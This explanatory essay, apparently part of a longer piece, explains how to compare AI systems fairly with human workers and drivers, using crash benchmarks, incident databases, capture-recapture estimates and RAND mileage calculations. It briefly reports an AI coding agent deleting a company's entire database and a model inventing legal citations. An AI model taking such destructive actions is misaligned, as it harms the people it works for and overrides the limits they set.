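In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI graded models by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A model could average 82% without meeting the standard on any task. If every task had five essential parts, a model that always got four right would average 80% but would not meet the standard on any of them.

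On Epoch's research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt, reuse existing ideas and have trouble identifying the main findings. GDPval may not reveal these weaknesses, because its requests state exactly what the client wants. However, Epoch's tasks come from one small research organisation, while GDPval's cover 44 occupations.

Epoch judged the models against the standard it expects of its staff, rather than against its staff's actual work. Employees sometimes fall short of such a standard, and Epoch's result does not show how often. If its staff fully met the standard on only 70% of tasks, the models would still be behind, but by less than a comparison with perfect employees suggests. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor. A company that normally hires contractors for such work might find these models good enough, even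 though they fell short of Epoch's standard for staff.

### Papers that understate AI

Many academic papers make AI look worse than it is because they test old or weak models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluated language models, and could score the models in 12,668 of them on an index of overall ability. The typical paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of the test, and this gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, higher-tier Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

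The 10.45 figure is uncertain because most papers do not state when the researchers ran the test, so Gringras and Salahshoor often had to estimate the date. For the 746 scored papers that gave a date, the typical gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may choose their models more carefully, so the smaller figure may be too low for the whole literature. By either figure, the typical paper tested a model that was behind the best available.

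Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Many recent models can work through a problem at length before answering, but only 21.2% of the full papers on such models state whether this feature was on. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small handicaps could add up. If nine separate settings each reduced a model's ability by 10%, and the losses were independent, it would keep only 39%. The settings interact in practice, so this figure is not an estimate.

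GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, depended heavily on the testing software. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the second setup is arguably the fairer comparison with them. But someone choosing a product needs to know which setup it uses.

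The abstracts of these papers make the problem worse. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of them draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. A doctor might read that AI fails at diagnosis when the researchers tested only a small, cheap model with no web search. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with better models, so their audit does not show how many of the negative findings would change, and some probably would not.

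Perrett and colleagues tested Codex 5.2, the most advanced suitable model available when they ran their study, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by the time their paper appeared in June 2026. Their results are good evidence that Codex 5.2 was unreliable at this task, but weaker evidence about the models companies can use now.

### AI incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database, collect cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Most entries come from news reports, so an event usually has to come to light, interest a journalist and be recognised as involving AI before it is recorded. No equivalent database exists for human workers. Some professions keep records of malpractice claims or disciplinary cases, but these cover only a small share of failures, and most office jobs have no similar records.

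Suppose AI agents and human engineers each delete a company's database by mistake once in a million working sessions. If the press reports one in ten of the AI's mistakes and one in 1,000 of the engineers', the AI will appear 100 times as dangerous. The bias can favor the AI when failures are less dramatic. A chatbot's bad tax advice may cost thousands of people a little money each without anyone writing about it, while a client who gets bad advice from an accountant knows whom to complain to.

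The databases also do not record how much people use AI. If incidents double in a year while use triples, the rate has fallen by a third, assuming that journalists report the same share of cases. If journalists lose interest, the count can fall while the rate rises. Lin and colleagues' 2026 warning against treating monitoring data as an evaluation applies to these databases as much as to crash reports.

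It can also be hard to decide whose failure an incident was. Perrett and colleagues cite press reports of faulty AI-written code that disrupted Amazon's cloud service for 13 hours, and of a law firm that filed documents citing cases a model had invented. An AI incident database will count the filing as a failure of AI, although a court may hold the lawyers responsible. Elish described the reverse pattern in aviation, where people blamed the pilot for a failure that the machine had helped to cause.

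The number of recorded incidents therefore cannot show whether AI makes more or fewer mistakes than the people it might replace, and a rising count cannot show that models are becoming less reliable. The entries are still useful for learning what can go wrong. Perrett and colleagues also mention an AI coding agent that deleted a company's entire database, and one such case is enough reason for other companies to restrict what their agents can delete.

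## How to design a fair comparison

A fair comparison of AI with people follows much the same steps whether the work is driving, reading scans, setting bail or writing reports. Researchers have to choose the right people to compare with, look for failures in the same way for both, compare them on similar work, collect enough of it, weigh the failures, and set the rules in advance. These steps don't settle how much better than people a machine should be before it replaces them, and safety researchers disagree about that.

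### 1. Start from the decision

The right comparator depends on the decision being made. If a city licenses driverless taxis for general use, they will replace all sorts of drivers, including drunk ones, so the average local driver is a sensible comparator. If the city only wants to offer rides home from bars, the taxis will mostly replace drunk drivers, and even a mediocre system might drive better than they would. A taxi company that wants to dismiss its drivers should compare the cars with those drivers, because a car that is safer than a drunk driver could still be less safe than they are.

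The decision also determines whether to test the AI alone or with the staff who will work alongside it.

| Decision | What to test | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to switch on a supervised driving system | The car with the system on | The same car and driver with it off |
| Whether to drop the second radiologist in a screening programme | One radiologist with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
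| Whether to show judges a risk score | Judges who see the score | Judges who don't |
| Whether to replace an analyst | The AI and whoever checks its work | The analyst and whoever checks theirs |

The Swedish breast screening trial came close to the second row.

A poorly chosen baseline can hide the danger that automation adds. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine automated cars that have 10% fewer deaths than the average car, entirely because of automatic emergency braking. These cars are more dangerous with the automation on than when driven by hand, but they still have fewer deaths than an older fleet that mostly lacks such brakes. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off,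 after adjustment.

Leaving out drunk drivers lowers the human benchmark considerably. In 2019, according to Koopman (2023), Americans had 1.10 road deaths per 100 million miles, and 28% of fatal crashes involved a driver impaired by alcohol. Removing 28% of the deaths would lower the benchmark to about 0.79. The true drop would be a little smaller, because the drunk drivers' miles should be removed too.

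### 2. Look for failures with the same instrument

The two detection probabilities are most likely to match if researchers use the same instrument to record AI and human failures. For driving, they can do this with a naturalistic driving study, in which they fit people's cars with cameras and motion sensors, let them drive as usual for months, and search the recordings for crashes. They can find scrapes that no driver would report.

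The University of Michigan's transportation research institute (UMTRI) used this approach to build a baseline for ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) explains that existing records can't be used to calculate a crash rate for dense city streets. National crash files show the type of road where each crash happened, but the mileage data don't show how far people drove on each type. Cruise, which wanted a benchmark for its driverless taxis, had rejected the national average for similar reasons.

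The study in Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* covered 5.6 million miles of human ridehail driving. It combined the University of Michigan's data from a large fleet with data from a Virginia Tech study that used more precise instruments. The researchers left out some faster roads, such as those with limits above 35 mph, according to PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*. This matched the streets where Cruise first planned to operate. General Motors and Cruise supported the work, so Cruise helped produce the human baseline it needed.

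Cruise and Waymo took their benchmark of 64.9 crashes per million miles from this study, although the figure included knocks against kerbs that operators did not have to report. Recording crashes with instruments makes a comparison fair only if both sides also use the same definition of a crash.

Scanlon and colleagues suggest a measurable threshold, such as a minimum change in speed. Many cars already have event recorders that must respond to a change of 5 mph, even if no airbag opens. An analyst could count only the crashes above that threshold in both fleets. The threshold works for collisions with other vehicles or solid objects, but a car that hits a pedestrian barely slows down, so those crashes need a separate count.

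A study of this size can measure minor crashes but not the most severe ones. At the human crash rates Waymo uses, 5.6 million miles of driving in San Francisco would include about 38 injury crashes and only about one with a serious injury or death. Police and hospital records are more useful for severe crashes because they cover far more driving and miss fewer of them.

Other fields can also use the same measure of failure for AI and people. Interval cancers are such a measure in screening, and insurance claims are close to one in driving. A hospital could have the same reviewers examine a random sample of cases handled with and without AI, provided the AI doesn't also change the notes they read.

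### Estimating the failures nobody recorded

When two imperfect lists of failures already exist, capture-recapture can estimate how many are on neither. Biologists use the method to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

With two lists, the calculation is:

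estimated total = failures on list A × failures on list B ÷ failures on both lists

In this invented city, there were really 1,000 crashes, but the analyst can see only the police and insurance records.

| Crashes | True number | Police | Insurers | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 200 | 160 | 180 | 144 | 200 |
| Minor | 800 | 160 | 240 | 48 | 800 |
| All, in one calculation | 1,000 | 320 | 420 | 192 | 700 |

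Police recorded 48 of the 240 minor crashes known to insurers, or 20%. If police also recorded 20% of the minor crashes that insurers didn't know about, then the 160 minor crashes in police records would be 20% of a total of 800. The two lists together contain 352 crashes, so the other 448 would be on neither.

The last row shows how the method can fail. The method assumes that a crash on one list is no more likely than any other crash to be on the second list. Serious crashes tend to appear on both, so pooling them with minor ones makes the lists look more complete than they are, and the estimate misses 300 crashes. Estimating serious and minor crashes separately fixes the problem in this example, but real crashes also differ in ways an analyst can't see.

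Missed matches between the lists cause the opposite error. If misspelt names or wrong dates hide 12 of the 48 minor crashes that appear on both lists, the estimate rises from 800 to 1,067.

NHTSA could use the method to estimate how many supervised-system crashes carmakers fail to report, since the agency already compares company reports with police files and news stories. However, carmakers learn of some crashes from the police and the news, so the lists are not independent, and the estimate would probably be too low.

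Sometimes the lists barely overlap. In the hospital study by Classen and colleagues, chart review found 354 cases of harm, discharge codes found 35 and voluntary reports found four. These add up to exactly the total of 393, which suggests that no case was counted under two methods, so the formula would divide by zero. The methods may have been detecting different kinds of harm, in which case the total could not be calculated from their overlap.

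### 3. Match the work

A machine can look better than people because it did easier work. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. A company that drove only on the safest type could have about 80% fewer deaths per mile than people on the most dangerous type without driving any better.

Scanlon and colleagues recommend listing the conditions known to affect risk, then checking how much each one matters and how unevenly the AI and the people encountered it. A condition causes much bias only if it has a large effect on risk and one side encountered it more often. The analyst can then compare the two only under conditions they shared, or weight the human failure rate to match the mix of conditions the AI worked in.

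This check is useful even for a condition that the analyst cannot match, such as the time of day in Waymo's case. Suppose the crash rate per mile is twice as high at night, when Waymo does 40% of its driving and people do 20% of theirs. People who drove at Waymo's hours would then have 17% more crashes than the benchmark rate (1.4 ÷ 1.2). If the shares were reversed, they would have 14% fewer. Neither error could explain an 82% reduction in injury crashes, but either could hide or create a difference of 10%. An operator should publish this calculation with a list of the conditions it could not match. Where outcomes are missing, as for jailed defendants, researchers can publish bounds.

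The RAVE checklist from Scanlon and colleagues is oddly lenient about differences in exposure. Dealing with them is only "recommended", while dealing with differences in reporting is "required". Both labels apply only where the data allow, so a lack of data can't explain the distinction. Given the fivefold range in Pennsylvania, dealing with differences in exposure should be required too.

Lin and colleagues rank studies that adjust for exposure above incident reports and regulatory monitoring as evidence for comparisons. But they warn that these studies' results still depend on how researchers built the benchmark and on where and under what conditions the system operated.

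### 4. Work out how much evidence is needed

Road deaths are so rare that a good safety record may prove very little. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. Their benchmark was the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

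Suppose the cars are exactly as dangerous as that benchmark. Their chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − 0.0000000109, and their chance of getting through *n* miles is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. To claim with 95% confidence that the cars are safer, a researcher needs a distance that cars this dangerous would have only a 5% chance of completing without a death:

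(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A rough shortcut is to use the distance over which human drivers would have three deaths. 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

One death changes the requirement. The researcher now needs a distance over which cars as dangerous as the benchmark would have only a 5% chance of zero deaths or one. If the expected number of deaths is *m*, that chance is:

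e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m) = 0.05, so m ≈ 4.74

Dividing 4.74 by the benchmark rate gives about 435 million miles. A second death would raise the requirement to 578 million. The operator should choose the distance beforehand, because extending the test after each death gives a dangerous car extra chances to pass.

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles would fall just short of this test even with no deaths. But the benchmark of 1.09 is a little unfair to an operator that counts every death in any crash involving its cars, because it counts each death once even if two vehicles were involved. The same mismatch of units affects crash rates. If the average fatal crash involved 1.5 vehicles, the matching benchmark would be 50% higher, and an operator with no deaths would need about 183 million miles to pass.

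A safer car can also fail the test by bad luck. Cars with half the human death rate would average about 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, with only a 22% chance of none. Kalra and Paddock calculate that cars would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing a 20% lower death rate. Showing the same improvement would take 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes.

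Large improvements are much easier to prove. If driverless cars had 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, they would have an 87% chance of no more than two deaths in 578 million miles, which is few enough to pass the test. A large driverless fleet could cover that distance, but only after the public had accepted the risk of letting it drive.

The human death rate also changes over time, and fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A car that matched the 1994 rate would have had a death rate 59% higher than human drivers did in 2013.

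Evidence other than driving can also count. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a safety researcher's post to a mailing list, argues that the calculation should start from the confidence engineers had before the cars went on the road, since nobody would release a vehicle without precautions. This can reduce the miles needed, but the result then depends heavily on how well founded that confidence was. The post concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

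The shortcut also applies to office and hospital work. To show that an AI system makes a catastrophic error in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks, a company would have to check about 3,000 tasks and find none. OpenAI's comparisons with professionals used 220 tasks, so even finding no catastrophic errors in them would rule out only rates above about 1.4%.

### 5. Weigh the failures

AI and people can fail equally often but cause very different amounts of harm, so researchers should report each level of severity separately before combining them. A large fall in dented bumpers does not imply an equal fall in deaths, because the two often have different causes. If researchers must use a single score, they should show how changing the weights affects the result, as was done in the Wisconsin bail trial.

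Some machine failures have no matching count for people. For example, a Cruise driverless taxi dragged a woman under the car because its software misread the collision. A comparison should list and describe such failures separately, since adding them to a crash total hides them and leaving them out makes the machine look better than it is.

Copies of one system also make the same mistakes. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 cars, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure on any day. If the failures are independent, there will be about one a day. If instead a shared fault gives the whole fleet a 1 in 10,000 daily chance of failing at once, the average is still one failure per day, but the failures will come 10,000 at a time, about 27 years apart on average. A five-year study would have an 83% chance of recording none.

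Koopman and Widen list a bad software update, a power cut that disables traffic lights and an overloaded mobile network as possible triggers of failures across a fleet. Human drivers also share some causes of error, such as ice or a badly marked junction, but a software update can't give them all the same fault at once. The calculations in step 4 treat every mile as a separate trial, so they overstate how much a fleet's record proves about shared faults. In medicine, a fault in one product could make every hospital that uses it miss the same type of tumour.

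Developers can deliberately test rare conditions that affect many cars at once, for instance by simulating a blackout, because more miles in ordinary conditions will not solve the problem of many cars failing for the same reason. They can also release updates to a few cars first. They should report how many failures had a common cause.

### 6. Fix the rules and let outsiders check

Researchers who choose outcomes after seeing the data can often find one that favours their system. Suppose a system is exactly as good as people, and its maker tests ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of wrongly favouring the system. The chance that at least one will do so is about 40%. The Swedish trial avoided this problem by setting in advance both its main outcome, interval cancers, and the limit it had to meet.

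Publishing raw counts lets others correct the result. Critics can use Waymo's list of crashes to remove the company's underreporting adjustment or change its benchmark, which they couldn't do with a percentage alone. An outside auditor could also check what the public can't see, such as mileage logs and crashes the company excluded.

Researchers should report failures per mile or per case, not miles between failures. Scanlon and colleagues show why with two automated cars. One goes 1 million miles between crashes, compared with 750,000 for people, and the other goes 500,000, compared with 250,000 for people. Both go 250,000 miles farther between crashes than people do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes than people and the second has 50% fewer.

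Medical guidelines go further than RAVE on advance planning.

| | RAVE | DECIDE-AI | STARD-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of study | Crash rates of automated cars already on the road | Early use of AI advice in real care | Accuracy of AI in diagnosis |
| Length | 15 recommendations | 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI | 40 items, 14 of them new for AI |
| Asks about a protocol or registration | No | Yes | Yes |

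*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was developed with more than 240 people and added items on datasets and fairness. *AUDIT-AI*, a study plan that follows the guideline, shows which items are new. A completed form, *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, also has entries for the registration number, where to find the protocol, and harm caused by the tests. The DECIDE-AI list, reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (2025), includes items on current practice and the intended users, which help a reader judge the comparator.

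RAVE also tells researchers how to handle mismatched records, and to choose assumptions that understate the machine's safety when they are unsure. The medical lists are mainly about disclosure, so a weak study can satisfy them by describing its weaknesses. But RAVE has no item on registering a plan or inviting an audit, and only recommends explaining why a study left out some outcomes. Its contributors included staff of Waymo, Cruise and the self-driving lorry company Torc, as well as university and insurance researchers.

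Registering a study in advance is harder when the crashes have already happened, because the researchers may already know the data. An operator could still publish its definitions before the next quarter begins and apply them whatever the results.

The comparison then has to be repeated. Koopman points out in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a software update, a new vehicle or a new city can make an old result outdated. Benchmark tests of language models also need to be repeated, and they need the disclosures about human participants that Wei and colleagues call for.

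### How much proof automation needs

RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves have argued that demanding too much proof would itself cause deaths. They modelled 500 possible futures for American roads. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them. In one, automated cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer than the average driver, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every future they modelled, and over the short term in most.

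Much of the difference comes from assuming that cars improve by driving among the public. In the first future, cars are nearly perfect five years before the cautious regulators allow any on sale. If developers could make the same progress with small test fleets and simulation, waiting would cause fewer deaths. The model's premise also looks optimistic now, because no such car went on general sale in 2020.

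A deeper difficulty is that a regulator could not know that cars had reached RAND's threshold before allowing them on the road in huge numbers. By the formula in Kalra's earlier work with Paddock, it would take about 51 billion miles, 188 times as far as Waymo has driven, to have an 80% chance of proving that cars are 10% safer. RAND acknowledges that nobody has an accepted way to tell when a car has reached a chosen level of safety. It also discloses that Kalra's husband co-founded Nuro, a company that develops self-driving vehicles, and says this had no influence on the work.

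Koopman agrees that automated cars should be no worse than people on average, but thinks they should meet other conditions too. He imagines automation cutting American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, with every remaining victim a child hit on a school crossing by a speeding car that ran a red light. He expects the public would not accept this. Koopman therefore wants separate limits on shifting risk to vulnerable groups, breaking traffic laws and failing to avoid crashes that a competent driver could. It should not matter who was legally to blame if the automated car had time to stop.

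The thought experiment shows that an average can hide an unacceptable pattern, but it isn't evidence that real cars create one. It also makes it easy to overlook the people a delayed car would have saved, because nobody can name them. Koopman writes, however, that once a car meets the average-risk condition, it should not be held back for further improvement on that measure.

The two sides differ most over what to do when a generally safe fleet has a dangerous flaw. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If the fleet stopped and people drove 10 million miles in its place, there would be about 31 more injury crashes, or 19 without the adjustment for underreporting. A flaw that threatened more harm than that would justify stopping every car. If the flaw threatened less harm, the operator could keep its cars away from the places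 where it matters, as Waymo did when it suspended motorway trips.

Public reaction can also decide the matter. Kalra told RAND that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths, so the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Cruise's experience supports that concern. It had to stop operating after the dragging crash even though it claimed that its data showed a large safety advantage, as Koopman told Autonomous Vehicle International. The public may also want a bigger improvement than RAND's 10%. A 2018 study cited by Koopman and Widen suggested that the public might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

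### Stating the threshold as a margin

A non-inferiority margin, stated before the test, is the largest shortfall that a decision-maker will accept. The Swedish trial's limit, for example, was 20% more interval cancers. A regulator can instead require proof of a minimum improvement.

The choice affects how much evidence the machine needs. These distances use the 2013 death rate and 95% confidence.

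| What the operator must show | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate less than 20% above people's | 229 million | 363 million |
| Death rate below people's | 275 million | 435 million |
| Death rate at least 50% below people's | 550 million | 870 million |

Kalra and Paddock suggest a non-inferiority test when people expect automated cars to be safer than human drivers but would accept a small shortfall. If the cars are really 20% safer, allowing a 20% margin cuts the test driving needed for an 80% chance of success from 11 billion miles to about 2.8 billion.

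Writing the margin down also makes it possible to calculate how many extra deaths it could allow. If automated cars did all American driving and were 20% more dangerous than people, they would cause about 7,900 more deaths a year than the 39,254 in 2024. A car that passes the test is probably safer than that, but the regulator has accepted the risk that it is barely within the margin.

Failures that neither the AI nor people could have prevented make a margin easier to meet, as new tumours did in the Swedish trial. A margin can also let performance decline over repeated updates. If each of five updates may be up to 10% worse than the version before, the last could be 61% worse than the original. Every version should therefore be compared with the same human benchmark, which regulators should revise as people's performance changes.

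Separate margins can also address Koopman's concern about shifted harm. A regulator might require an overall injury crash rate at least 50% below the human rate and, for crashes that injure pedestrians, a rate no more than 10% above the human one. Waymo would easily pass the overall test because, allowing for chance, its injury crash rate is at least 70% below the human rate even without the underreporting adjustment. The pedestrian test would need more miles for the same precision, because fewer crashes involve pedestrians.
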